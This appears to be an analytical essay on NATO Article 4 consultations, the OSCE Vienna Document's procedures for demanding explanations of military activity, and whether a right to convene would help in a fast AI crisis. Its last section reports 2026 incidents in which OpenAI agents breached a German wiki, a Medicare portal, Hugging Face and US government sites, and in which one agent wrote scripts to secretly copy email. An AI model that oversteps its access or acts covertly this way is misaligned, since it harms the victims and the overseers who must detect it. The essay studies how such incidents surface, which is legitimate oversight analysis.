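The request by eight allies in February 2022 probably made the least difference. The Belfer Center lists stronger defences on the eastern flank and faster accession for Finland and Sweden as responses to it. But Russia had just launched a full-scale invasion next to NATO's territory, and the allies would almost certainly have strengthened their defences without an Article 4 request. Finland and Sweden also had to decide for themselves whether to join. The request showed that the eight governments were united and alarmed, but that was already obvious.

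The results in 2014 were more modest, and some are easier to attribute to the meeting. According to Bakhtadze, the allies agreed to keep assessing what the crisis meant for their security, to go on consulting Ukraine and to engage with Russia through the NATO-Russia Council, all of which governments can settle at one meeting. The Belfer Center adds that Bulgaria, Romania and Turkey sent forces to the Black Sea and that allies increased aid to Ukraine, though individual governments could have done both without meeting in Brussels.

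Turkey's requests in 2015 and 2020 led to expressions of solidarity but no agreement on specific action, according to Bakhtadze, although NATO continued to protect Turkey against missiles from Syria. The Belfer Center reports that NATO also strengthened Turkey's air defences in 2020, whereas DW's *What are NATO Articles 4 and 5?* (2022) reports that it took no action. DW also dates the consultations to about a year before its November 2022 article, well over a year too late, so its account may not be very careful. The Belfer Center and DW may also differ on whether reinforcing an existing mission some weeks after the meeting would count as a response.

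The best evidence that Article 4 caused a measure would be help that the allies refused before a request and granted soon after it. Only the 2003 case comes close, and several other things changed that week. There is also some evidence against a causal effect. In December 2026, after missiles fell in Poland, NATO's top commander was considering reinforcements there without an Article 4 request, according to Defence24's *Russian missiles in Poland. Allies cautious over NATO Article 4*.

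The joint statements are easier to credit to the requests. The allies might have condemned Russia's flights over Estonia anyway, but the request gave them a meeting at which their silence would have been noticeable. The statement had some value for Estonia because all 32 allies publicly endorsed its position in a dispute with Russia over twelve minutes of flight. It is much harder to tell whether that made Russian pilots more careful.

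## Why NATO members sometimes decide against Article 4

Estonia could probably have had its meeting without invoking Article 4. A government considering the article is therefore mostly deciding whether to invoke it for a meeting it can get anyway. Invoking it leads people to expect a result, and if the allies produce nothing, the government has publicly asked for help and not received it. Poland and Denmark have each decided twice since 2022 that they were better off not invoking it.

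### Poland in 2022 and Denmark in 2025 and 2026

On 15 November 2022, during a heavy Russian attack on Ukraine, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, near the Ukrainian border. The Polish government said that night that it was considering invoking Article 4. By the next day the evidence pointed to a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile, and the prime minister said that invoking the article might not be necessary. Polish investigators later reached the same conclusion about the missile, according to UA.News' *An “Air Shield” for Warsaw* (2026).

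The ambassadors met on 16 November anyway, which may be why Kommersant counts Przewodów as a Polish use of Article 4. NATO's list does not include it. Poland could have invoked the article, because missiles landing on Polish villages from a war next door threaten Poland whoever fired them. But a request on the first night would have looked like an accusation against Russia, and Poland would have had to explain it a day later. Poland lost nothing by waiting, since the allies were meeting in any case.

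Denmark had a similar problem in September 2025, when drones forced Copenhagen's airport to close and people reported more of them over other airports and military bases. The Danish government considered invoking Article 4 but decided against it. It had not established who was flying the drones, so it was unclear whom the allies would condemn. Poland and Estonia had both used the article that month, and a third request might have attracted less attention. NATO stepped up its surveillance of the Baltic region without a request, and several allies lent Denmark anti-drone equipment for a European summit in Copenhagen.

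In January 2026, US President Donald Trump was pressing to take over Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom. Denmark could have invoked Article 4, which makes no exception for threats from another NATO member.

If Denmark had requested consultations under Article 4, the United States could have blocked any statement that criticised it. The allies could not have avoided this by moving the question to another committee, as they did with France in 2003, because the United States sits on all of NATO's main committees. A request might still have isolated the United States by making the other allies take sides in front of it, but it would also have made public a split in the alliance that Denmark relies on for protection from Russia. Denmark could seek European support directly, without the United States present, and that was probably the better choice.

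### The missiles of 20 November 2026

Poland's latest decision not to use Article 4 came after a more serious incident. On 20 November 2026, three objects crossed into south-eastern Poland and crashed. Poland had put its Patriot batteries on alert and sent up fighters. Kommersant cites press reports that the pilot of a Swedish Gripen had permission to shoot but could not because of poor visibility. There were no reports of casualties or damage.

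Early reports described two missiles and a drone. Polish investigators later identified all three objects as Russian Kh-101 cruise missiles, made at a plant in Dubna, near Moscow. They came down about 35 kilometres from a site where "coalition of the willing" troops were training for a possible post-war mission in Ukraine, according to ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026). Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, called the incident a Russian provocation. The Kremlin denied the accusation.

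Polish media reported that the government first wanted to invoke Article 4. Over the weekend, NATO's Secretary General, Mark Rutte, visited Warsaw, and the Polish defence minister spoke by phone to General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander. Poland settled for an emergency meeting of the Council on Monday 23 November. According to Kommersant, the two kinds of meeting have essentially the same format, although Article 4 consultations may be held at a higher level and carry much more political weight.

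Although no member made a formal request, the Council met three days after the incident, a day sooner than it had for Estonia's formal request in 2025.

After the meeting, NATO's spokesperson called the incident dangerous, said that Russia bore "full responsibility" and expressed the allies' solidarity with Poland. Her statement, reproduced by the Greek news site Enikos (2026), added that Grynkewich had authorised the deployment of an AWACS aircraft and was considering sending more equipment. An AWACS is a large radar aircraft that can detect low-flying missiles and drones from far away. Poland got one aircraft and a weaker statement than Estonia had obtained with its formal request. The meeting may not have led to the deployment, because the statement described it as already authorised.

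Poland asked its allies for F-35 fighters and reconnaissance equipment, according to Gândul's *NATO ezită să trimită noi sisteme de apărare aeriană*, a Romanian account of reporting by Politico. The allies did not agree to transfer any of their own. Diplomats said that equipment was scarce and that governments were reluctant to put what they had under NATO command. One described the allies as rather overstretched. Romania had asked for equipment in October, after drone attacks on merchant ships in the Black Sea, and was still waiting for it. A formal request under Article 4 from either country would not have made more equipment available.

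### The dispute over shooting missiles down over Ukraine

At the same meeting, Poland raised the idea of shooting down Russian missiles and drones over Ukraine, before they reached NATO's airspace. The other allies showed little enthusiasm for it. On 1 December Rutte told reporters, "The fact is, there is no consensus on this."

The Polish foreign minister, Radek Sikorski, had argued that a missile approaching Poland was already a direct threat, and that destroying it over Ukraine, at Ukraine's request, would count as self-defence. But he was cautious about the damage that shooting it down might cause. Other governments worried about the legal risks and about being drawn into the war. If Sikorski was right about self-defence, Poland would not legally need NATO's permission. But if Russia retaliated, the other allies would have to decide whether to defend Poland, so they had good reason to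 want a say beforehand.

NATO's foreign ministers met on 2 December and did not agree on any strong response. Even an attempt to draft a forceful written statement failed, according to a summary of Politico's reporting by the Estonian broadcaster ERR. Sikorski asked the allies to consider sending a modified version of his proposal to NATO's military authorities for review. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, saw no reason why a narrower plan, under which Poland would act alone, should be controversial. Rutte said there was no consensus on that plan either.

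This makes Poland's decision not to invoke Article 4 easier to understand. The allies would have had the same disagreement at an Article 4 meeting, with more journalists expecting a result. But avoiding the article did not hide the disagreement for long. Rutte publicly confirmed it eight days after the emergency meeting.

### Explanations for Poland's restraint

Experts cited by Kommersant gave three reasons for Poland's decision not to invoke Article 4. NATO's operation Eastern Sentry already let Poland coordinate with its allies in real time. Troops from eleven allied countries were in Poland for exercises. And Polish representatives were part of the EU's delegation to revived peace talks on Ukraine, which gave the Polish government a reason to stay calm.

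The first two reasons are weaker than they look. Eastern Sentry and the visiting troops were in place on 20 November, and the missiles still came down in Poland, which could equally be a reason to ask for more. The talks are a better explanation, because a formal request would have been a public step against Russia at an awkward moment. According to ERR, the United States had a similar concern and wanted to keep the Kremlin willing to negotiate.

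Reuters reported a different reason on 2 December. According to Defence24's summary, some European allies were holding back from Article 4 because they did not know how much support the United States would give them. Washington was reviewing how many troops to keep in Europe at the time. If the American ambassador had offered only sympathy at an Article 4 meeting, Moscow would have learned that American support was limited, which European governments would rather leave uncertain. This fear would also explain why Romania and Bulgaria made no request, although diplomats described Russian threats to both.

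### Whether frequent use would devalue the article

Another explanation comes from unnamed diplomats quoted in the newsletter Rapporteur, whose claims spread mainly through summaries in other outlets. According to Kommersant's *Rapporteur* (2026), the Secretary General's office had advised members not to use Article 4 because it worried that frequent use would make the procedure meaningless. The Russian news site Life.ru instead attributes the worry about frequent use to two diplomats, and the claim that the office had advised restraint to another. If Life.ru's version is right, only one anonymous source reported the advice, and the worry may have been the diplomats' own rather than the office's.

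Unser Mitteleuropa's *NATO rät Mitgliedstaaten zu Zurückhaltung bei Krisenkonsultationen* adds, from the same report, the more practical concern that invoking Article 4 puts NATO under pressure to propose a solution or take a public position, though the article requires neither. The pressure comes from publicity and falls partly on the Secretary General, who has to face the press afterwards whether or not the allies have agreed on anything. His office therefore has its own reasons to prefer quieter meetings.

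The record shows little sign of overuse. Members had invoked the article three times since the start of 2022, most recently fourteen months before the missiles fell. UA.News counts at least eight incidents in Polish airspace since February 2022, but Poland invoked Article 4 over only one incursion, the drones of September 2025. The worry makes more sense as a prediction, because if every incursion on the eastern flank led to a request, the Council might issue much the same statement every few weeks.

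The worry about overuse also explains this case poorly. A government that wanted to save Article 4 for serious incidents would presumably use it when three cruise missiles landed on its territory. Doubt about American support, by contrast, makes a government most cautious when it most needs help. That doubt, or the peace talks, therefore explains Poland's behaviour more easily than a wish to keep the article special. If the Secretary General's office urged Poland in particular to hold back, the advice could have mattered more than this suggests. Knowing when Poland received any such advice would help to settle the question.

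Members have good reason to use Article 4 more often. The treaty lets each member judge whether it is threatened, but if an official in Brussels discourages requests, people who are not under threat make part of that judgement. Frequent use would also make it less embarrassing when a meeting produces only a statement, and frequent use of Article 99 might do the same for a letter that goes unanswered.

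Russia could also conclude from the allies' restraint that they had come to tolerate more, since they held Article 4 consultations over about twenty drones in 2025 but not over three cruise missiles in 2026. Kęstutis Budrys, the Lithuanian foreign minister, said on 2 December that NATO should not provoke Moscow, but that doing nothing would show the Russians they could do as they liked. Three NATO diplomats made a similar point to Politico. They were talking about NATO's response in general, not Article 4, and more meetings would have met their concern only if the allies had agreed to act. In Poland, Świerczyński's *Po rosyjskiej prowokacji. Czy NATO reaguje zbyt łagodnie?* (2026) reported criticism that the alliance lacked a firm answer on the day it held the emergency meeting and approved the air support.

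The best argument against invoking Article 4 often is that repeated requests that produce nothing would expose the allies' disagreements. That risk is serious while the allies are as divided as they were in December 2026. It is smaller when a member wants something they can readily give, such as a joint statement about who was responsible. Estonia received what it asked for in 2025, which was little more than such a statement.

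### The proposed EU counterpart

In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed that the European Union set up its own mechanism for responding quickly to security threats, modelled on Article 4. According to the Russian news site Nakanune, it would work by consensus and cover security incidents short of direct armed aggression. Nakanune also reports a fear that the mechanism could compete with NATO.

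The mechanism would be most useful to Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta, which belong to the EU but not to NATO and so cannot invoke Article 4. It would also let European governments consult formally without the United States, which would have suited Denmark in January 2026. But it would leave out Norway, Turkey and the United Kingdom, and the EU has no equivalent of NATO's military command to send a radar aircraft after the meeting. The EU's strengths are in sanctions, trade and regulation, which may work better as a response to sabotage or a cyberattack than to a missile.

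If the EU mechanism works by consensus, a single government could block a joint response, as it can at NATO. Members of both organisations would also have to choose where to take a threat, and Russia might see a request made only to the EU as a sign that the government doubted American support.

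## The OSCE procedure for demanding an explanation of military activity

The OSCE's Vienna Document lets any participating state demand an explanation of another's military activity, and the state that receives the demand has 48 hours to answer. Russia is a participating state, but it belongs to neither NATO nor the EU, so Poland could not question it through either organisation about the missiles of November 2026. Neither Article 99 nor Article 4 obliges the government causing the alarm to explain itself.

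### How the procedure works

The procedure is in Chapter III of the document's 2011 edition and dates from the first edition, of 1990. It applies to "unusual and unscheduled activities" of military forces outside their normal peacetime locations, if they are militarily significant, according to Dunay (2001), in *Coping with Uncertainty*, a study of its first decade. A state doesn't have to border the country it questions. It proceeds in three steps:

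1. The worried state sends its questions. The other state must reply within 48 hours, and every participating state receives both the questions and the reply.
2. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the worried state may ask for a meeting with the other state, which must take place within 48 hours. Other interested states can attend.
3. The worried state may also ask for a meeting of all participating states, again within 48 hours. The OSCE's Permanent Council and its Forum for Security Co-operation, which deals with military matters, then meet jointly to assess the situation and recommend ways to stabilise it.

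The three limits add up to 144 hours, or six days, which is the longest the process should take if the worried state makes each request immediately, though it can pause between steps. Dunay found the text unclear on whether the second step is compulsory, but in practice states could skip it, which would cut the maximum to four days. He warned that a state that skips it may have no further step to take if the troops keep moving.

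Six days is slow compared with the Security Council, which often meets on the day a war starts. But two of those days are for getting an answer, and the worried state needs nobody else's support at any stage. A vote on the agenda cannot stop the meeting, whereas five such votes stopped Security Council meetings between 2000 and 2025.

The document also requires a reply to give "answers to questions raised" and any other relevant information needed to explain the activity and dispel the concern, a requirement the American delegation quoted in February 2022. Like other OSCE commitments, this one is politically but not legally binding, and there is no penalty for breaking it.

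### The procedure for emergency meetings

In June 1991, governments meeting in Berlin added a second procedure, often called the Berlin mechanism, for emergencies that were not purely military. A state can use it when another breaks the organisation's basic principles, or when a major disruption endangers peace, security or stability. It also begins with a question that the other state must answer within 48 hours.

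The main difference is that the worried state needs twelve others to support its request for an emergency meeting. The draft had required twelve states in all. The Soviet Union had this raised to thirteen so that the twelve members of the European Community could not call a meeting by themselves. Dunay thought the change mattered little, because other democracies would surely have joined them.

The supporters have 48 hours to come forward, and the meeting takes place two to three days later. Including the time for the reply, the process can take about a week. The meeting may last no more than two days. It has a single agenda item, worded as in the notice, and nobody may amend it. A similar rule in the Security Council would have prevented the argument over the Congo item in 1960 and Russia's failed attempt in 2018 to get a meeting under a slanted title.

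The United States had opposed this mechanism in 1990. It changed its mind after Soviet troops shot demonstrators in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, in January 1991 and a violent collapse of the Soviet Union began to look possible.

### Yugoslavia in 1991 and other early uses

Governments used both procedures within days when fighting broke out in Slovenia in late June 1991. Austria used the Chapter III procedure to question Yugoslavia about military activity near its border, which led to a meeting of all 35 members in Vienna on 1 July (Los Angeles Times, *Yugoslavia and Slovenia Seem Headed for War*). Italy and Hungary also used that procedure that year. Luxembourg invoked the emergency mechanism less than two weeks after governments had created it. The twelve Community members, Austria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Switzerland called for a meeting, giving the request sixteen supporters,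 three more than it needed. The emergency meeting opened in Prague on 3 July.

The meetings were fast but achieved little. Governments appealed for an end to the fighting and offered to help restore peace. They considered sending observers, but only if the Yugoslav authorities agreed, according to the OSCE's *First Emergency Meeting of the CSO*. The organisation could act only unanimously, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Condemns Use of Force to Preserve Unity*, and Yugoslavia was a member while Slovenia and Croatia were not. Yugoslavia could therefore block any decision about itself, much as a permanent member can in the Security Council.

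Both procedures then fell largely out of use. Three of the four emergency meetings in the first half of the 1990s were about the former Yugoslavia, and the fourth was about Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory Armenia and Azerbaijan were fighting over.

The Belarusian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the delegation of Belarus* (2022) lists later uses of Chapter III. In 1999 Belarus sent questions to several states about NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. It complained that some of them ignored its requests and that the recipients resented being asked. Georgia and Russia both used the procedure in 2008, the year they went to war with each other. Others used it over Ukraine in 2014 and 2017. Belarus was itself being questioned at the meeting where it recounted this history, and it was arguing that the procedure had never done any good and had only raised tensions. But its experience in 1999 suggests that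 western governments, too, can dislike the procedure when someone uses it on them.

On 30 April 2014, after annexing Crimea, Russia dropped out of a Permanent Council meeting that was due to discuss Ukraine. UPI (2014) reported that its representative, Andrei Kelin, saw no point in attending to explain Russia's military actions near the Ukrainian border. This was a regular meeting and not necessarily part of the Chapter III procedure, but Russia later used much the same reasoning.

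### Ukraine's questions to Russia in 2021 and 2022

Russia massed troops near Ukraine twice in less than a year, and both times Ukraine went through all three steps of Chapter III. In February 2022 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania also questioned Belarus, where Russian troops had arrived for the joint exercise Union Resolve.

| Request | Reply | Meeting with the state under question | Meeting of all states |
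|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine to Russia, 7 April 2021 | Russia denied any such activity | 10 April: Russia stayed away | 14 April |
| Baltic states to Belarus, 9 February 2022 | 11 February: incomplete, according to the Baltic states | 14 February: Belarus attended | 16 February: Belarus attended, Russia stayed away |
| Ukraine to Russia, 11 February 2022 | 14 February: Russia denied that Chapter III applied | 15 February: Russia stayed away | 18 February: Russia stayed away |

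Each case took seven days from the first question to the full meeting, one day longer than the combined time limits. In 2021 this was partly because Ukraine took about two days after the 10 April meeting to request the next one. Ukrinform's *Ukraine initiates new OSCE meeting over Russian troops at border* gives the deadline for the full meeting as the morning of 14 April, and the OSCE met that day. The timetable worked about as well as anyone could expect, given that the state being questioned boycotted the process.

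Thirty-nine states attended the consultations in April 2021, according to a Ukrainian statement published by the OSCE (2021). At the full meeting four days later, governments called on Russia to reduce tensions and made recommendations. Russia maintained that its actions needed no further explanation. Ukraine later complained that Russia had announced a withdrawal that April but left equipment near the border and then sent reinforcements.

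In February 2022 the Ukrainian foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, announced that Russia had failed to respond to his government's questions. But Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokesperson, said on 15 February that Russia had sent a formal reply the day before, according to Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*. If this was Russia's first reply, it probably missed the 48-hour deadline, but she described it as "reiterating" Russia's position, so there may have been an earlier message.

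Russia replied that it was conducting no significant military activity that required notice under the Vienna Document, so Chapter III did not apply. This conflates two rules. The document requires states to give advance notice of activities involving at least 9,000 troops, while Chapter III lets them ask about unscheduled activities that worry them. An activity could fall below the notice threshold and still justify a question. At the full meeting of 18 February, recorded in the OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting* (2022), Sweden argued that a state under question does not get to decide whether others have reason to worry.

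Russia's claim was also implausible on the facts. Ukraine estimated that between 126,500 and 150,000 Russian troops were near its border and in Crimea. The United States put the total at 169,000 to 190,000, including troops in Belarus, internal security units and Russian-led forces in eastern Ukraine. Even the lowest estimate was fourteen times the threshold for giving notice.

Forty-four states took part in the consultations of 15 February. They asked where the Russian units were, how many there were and when they would go home. Three days later they repeated the questions at the full meeting, which lasted two hours and ten minutes. Many also urged Russia to host a visit to the areas concerned. The document allows for such visits but does not require them. The official journal contains the states' statements and recommendations but lists no joint decision. Russia invaded Ukraine six days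 after the meeting.

### What Belarus said

Belarus, by contrast, took part, replying within two days, sending further information on 12 February, and attending both meetings. It argued that the exercise was too small to require notice and that Belarus had already been more open than the rules demanded. It had also invited Lithuania and Latvia to send observers to the last phase of the exercise.

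The Baltic governments found this unsatisfactory because Belarus gave no troop numbers and no date for the Russians to leave. Lithuania pointed out that a Belarusian general had announced in January that almost all the country's armed forces would take part, which made it hard to believe that the exercise involved fewer than 9,000 troops. The American delegation estimated that Russia had roughly 30,000 troops in Belarus.

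In its reply, Belarus did admit that some units from Russia's Eastern Military District were performing tasks outside the exercise, according to Lithuania's statement in the OSCE's *84th (Special) Joint Meeting* (2022). Belarus described these tasks as border defence measures that its own forces could not carry out. So some of the Russian troops near Ukraine's northern border had a job that would not necessarily end with the exercise on 20 February. The Baltic states and the United States asked what that job was but did not get a convincing answer. On 24 February, Russian forces invaded Ukraine from Belarus as well as from Russia.

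Belarus complained that the Baltic states had settled on their next step before reading its reply, and that it had learned their reaction from the media. The charge that they were using the procedure for a political purpose was partly true. Latvia told the full meeting that the process was really about foreign troops on Ukraine's border, not about Belarus or the Baltic states. The rules allow this, and the concern about the troops turned out to be justified. But a state has less reason to answer candidly if it expects its answers to be used in a press statement.

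### Whether a refusal is a useful warning

The procedure was meant to get information, and it got almost none from Russia. That is a fairer criticism than its failure to stop the invasion, which began thirteen days after Ukraine's second set of questions, because the procedure could never have prevented a planned war. As early as 2001, Dunay wrote that such procedures cannot work on "determined, malicious leaderships" with a premeditated agenda. He thought their designers had assumed that any new conflict in Europe would not result from a state's lasting, malign intentions, so attention from other governments would be enough to change the state's behaviour.

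Defenders of the procedure can reply that Russia's refusal to explain was informative. If Russia had really been holding an exercise, it could easily have calmed everyone down by saying so and giving the dates when the units would return. On 18 February, the British delegation said the only logical conclusion was that Russia's intentions were "malign". Canada asked what Russia had to hide.

This argument has a serious weakness, because Russia had also refused to take part in April 2021 and did not invade Ukraine that spring. According to the British delegation, Russia also announced on 16 February 2022 that it would never take part in the procedure. A refusal is evidence of an attack only if a state planning one is more likely to refuse than a state that isn't. Suppose Russia would refuse nine times in ten, whether it was planning an invasion or only wanted to frighten Ukraine. Ukraine then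 couldn't use a refusal to work out which of the two it faced.

By the same logic, a refusal from Belarus would have been more informative, since Belarus had shown some willingness to answer. But Belarus did answer, and Russia still invaded Ukraine from Belarusian territory, so a partial answer is not very reassuring either.

Russia's denial was probably more informative than its absence. Russia claimed there was no significant military activity when it had well over 100,000 troops near Ukraine's border, and other governments could see from satellite images that this was false. In mid-February, Russia also announced that some units were returning home, but it declined to give Ukraine and its partners the dates and locations they requested, which would have supported the announcement. This made the announcement harder to believe, although Ukraine already distrusted it because of what had happened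 in 2021.

Governments drew different conclusions from the refusal. Latvia thought it showed that Russia wanted to put pressure on Ukraine and raise regional tension, a lesser aim than invasion. France and Germany said they would hold Russia to its promise to send some troops home, but had not yet seen convincing action. They also announced that their staff would stay in the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine. The United States warned that Russia could invade at any moment, but based this on troop numbers and intelligence it had before the meeting.

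The procedure's clearest benefit was a shared record. All the participating states received Ukraine's questions, and 44 of them heard that Russia would not discuss those questions. This made it harder for Russia to claim later that nobody had asked for its side, and may have made it easier for governments to agree on sanctions after the invasion. It is much less certain that the procedure changed any government's preparations beforehand. The best evidence would be the French and German assessments written between 11 and 24 February, because those two governments still seemed to hope for a withdrawal. Russia's refusal had some value as a warning if the assessments cite it as a reason to expect an attack, but probably had little if they mention only satellite images and American intelligence.

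On 14 February the OSCE's Secretary General also sent the participating states a letter warning of the risk of escalation, which did not require Russia's cooperation. Georgia cited the letter at the full meeting as proof of how serious the situation was. The letter resembled an Article 99 warning, but the build-up was already widely reported by then.

### The Vienna Document in 2026

The 2011 edition was still the latest in 2026. Under its own terms, governments were meant to reissue it at intervals of five years or less, so they have missed at least two new editions. The wiki article *Vienna Document* lists changes that were proposed around 2016:

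- requiring notice of smaller military activities;
- strengthening the Chapter III procedure;
- allowing more or better inspections;
- sending independent fact-finding missions;
- keeping a central OSCE database of the main weapons each state holds.

After the OSCE's ministerial meeting of December 2020, 43 of its 57 states declared that they wanted to update the Vienna Document, but that was not enough because the OSCE works by consensus. Lithuania and the United States called for modernisation again at the meeting on Belarus in February 2022, eight days before the invasion of Ukraine.

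Lower thresholds would have helped little in 2022, because a government that can describe 150,000 troops as insignificant could do the same under a stricter limit. Independent fact-finding would have been more useful, since it would not have relied on Russia's account of its own forces. But inspectors would still have needed permission to enter, and Russia and Belarus had already cited the COVID-19 pandemic to turn away inspectors under the existing rules while moving tens of thousands of troops.

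Russia's participation is the larger problem. In February 2022 it declared that it would never take part in the risk-reduction procedure. If it still holds to that, other states can send it questions and meet without it, but they can't expect an answer. The procedure could still be useful between states that want to avoid a war and might misread each other's exercises, which is the situation it was designed for. However, those states are also the most likely to call each other directly instead of using it.

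Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states inside and outside the OSCE region should draw on the Vienna Document to make their military uses of AI more transparent and predictable. Chapter III would need a new trigger for that purpose, because its current one depends on troops leaving their normal locations, which other governments can usually see before they ask for an explanation.

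## Would a right to convene help in a fast AI crisis?

An AI crisis could begin without anything that other governments can see, such as troops leaving their bases. For a right to convene to help in one, five things have to happen:

1. Someone outside the developer learns of the danger in time.
2. That person reaches a holder of the right.
3. The holder uses it.
4. The body meets before the matter is settled.
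5. The meeting changes what states do.

The whole sequence can be unlikely to succeed even if each step is likely to. If each of the five steps had an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones had succeeded, all five would succeed about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80 per cent figure is made up. Even a one-in-three chance might justify keeping a right that takes little effort to maintain.

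### Learning of the danger in time

Three incidents in 2026 involving OpenAI's agents give some evidence on how soon outsiders find out.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI found it | When the public learned | When governments learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents took over a disused German wiki | Two months, in the spring | Weeks before confirming it | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | OpenAI reported it to the European Commission, date not public |
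| An agent opened files on an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 23 September | 10 September |
| Agents attacked Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 18 or 19 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI | Police by 16 July; White House adviser by 23 July |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack itself. It told law enforcement and went public on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence on its own side only on 18 or 19 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and admitted this publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026). By 23 July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed, according to Reuters' *Trump tech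 adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026).

TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. No one outside the company could have acted on either warning.

The Medicare case took much longer. The portal publishes statistics about Australia's public health insurance, and the agent opened both public and non-public files there. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old test runs after the Hugging Face attack. It emailed the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, 84 days after the breach by Tom's Hardware's count (*Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*). The company had spent the last four weeks of that time "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's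 *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that without the email the breach "might not have been discovered" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

These cases support a serious objection to the first premise: the developer may be the only party able to detect the danger, and may not notice it either. One reply is that a crisis big enough to bring governments together would have victims who notice it, as Hugging Face did. Outside researchers also found the agents on the German wiki. But victims may see the damage without knowing its source. Between 16 and 21 July, a government could have asked for a meeting about an attack by an AI agent, but could not have said whose agent it was. The first premise is therefore fairly safe for a disruptive attack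 but much weaker for an agent that quietly collects access it might use later, even though a warning would be most valuable in that case.

Incident-reporting laws did little to help. California, Illinois and New York require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define in the same four categories. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three require actual harm. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A California official told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. OpenAI has also signed an EU code of practice that gives companies five days to report cybersecurity breaches and fifteen to report other serious harm. But the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to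 models on the market, and TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible for the July attack. Even a report filed within five days would go to a regulator, which would then have to tell someone with a right to convene.

OpenAI seems to have become quicker to report incidents. On 18 November it disclosed one from a few weeks earlier, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Kwon had told the Australian inquiry in October that the company had learned to inform people "even with partial information". This policy is better for early warning, but it is voluntary, and partial information will sometimes be wrong.

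False alarms are a problem too. In November 2026, computer failures disrupted Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the American aviation regulator. Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, said on television that a technology contact thought superintelligence might be behind them, although he was 98 per cent sure they were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that investigators traced the aviation problem to the installation of a router and that JPMorgan found a software bug. If the Secretary-General had acted on Mullin's remark, the Security Council would have met to discuss failures, at least two of which had ordinary technical causes.

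### Reaching a holder

It took nine days for OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal to lead to anyone telling the Australian prime minister's office. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs those days from messages that the government released to parliament:

- 10 September, 2.42 a.m.: OpenAI emails an address for tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.
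- 11 September, 2.12 p.m.: staff find the message in their daily check of the inbox.
- 14 September: after the weekend, staff begin checking whether the flaw is real.
- 15 September: they confirm it and rate the incident as low impact, then inform the country's cyber intelligence agency and take the portal offline.
- 17 September: the agency's security chief briefs the responsible minister's advisers.
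- 19 September: the minister's team tells the prime minister's office. Australia's AI Safety Institute also hears about it that day.

Most of these steps were reasonable for a software flaw in a statistics website. The security chief said the initial effort had gone into verifying the problem and limiting the damage. But nobody's first task was to ask whether the same company's agents had got into other governments' systems. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed data from some American government websites, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026). By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations around the world.

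A low-impact incident is a poor guide to how quickly governments would respond to an emergency. If a company's chief executive telephoned a minister to say that its agents were damaging a power grid, the message would not sit in an inbox for a day and a half. A person with a warning also needs to reach only one holder of the right to convene. Any of the Security Council's 15 members can request a Council meeting, and any of NATO's 32 members can request one at NATO, so someone whom one government ignores can try another.

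This reply works better for famous people than for junior ones. An engineer who saw the danger before the company admitted it would have to break confidentiality, and the official who took the call would have no quick way to check the claim. Latvia and Greece took a small step towards solving this problem in late 2026 by creating an informal expert group on emerging threats among Council members (Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*). If diplomats in the group got to know some AI researchers, an engineer with a warning might at least find an ambassador who understood it.

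### Whether the holder would use the right

The developer's own government is the most likely to hear of a crisis first, and it has the most reason to keep the matter quiet. The day before the Council's AI meeting in September 2026, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI and said the United States would monitor AI through its Justice Department, Arab News reported. A government with that attitude would probably contact the company before the Council. China would have similar reasons to keep quiet if a Chinese company were responsible.

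However, only one holder of the right needs to use it, and a victim's government has different interests. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, announced the Medicare breach in New York four days after his office learned of it, and complained about it to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Any government that had suffered serious damage would presumably be at least as angry.

The released messages make this somewhat less reassuring. On 18 September the minister's staff worried that OpenAI might publish first, and the security chief planned to ask the company not to comment publicly unless both sides agreed. A victim can also be embarrassed and may want time to prepare its explanation. As far as is publicly known, Australia did not ask for an urgent Council meeting. That was sensible, since the breach of a statistics portal did not threaten international peace, but it means that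 nobody has yet had to decide whether to request a meeting over a serious AI incident.

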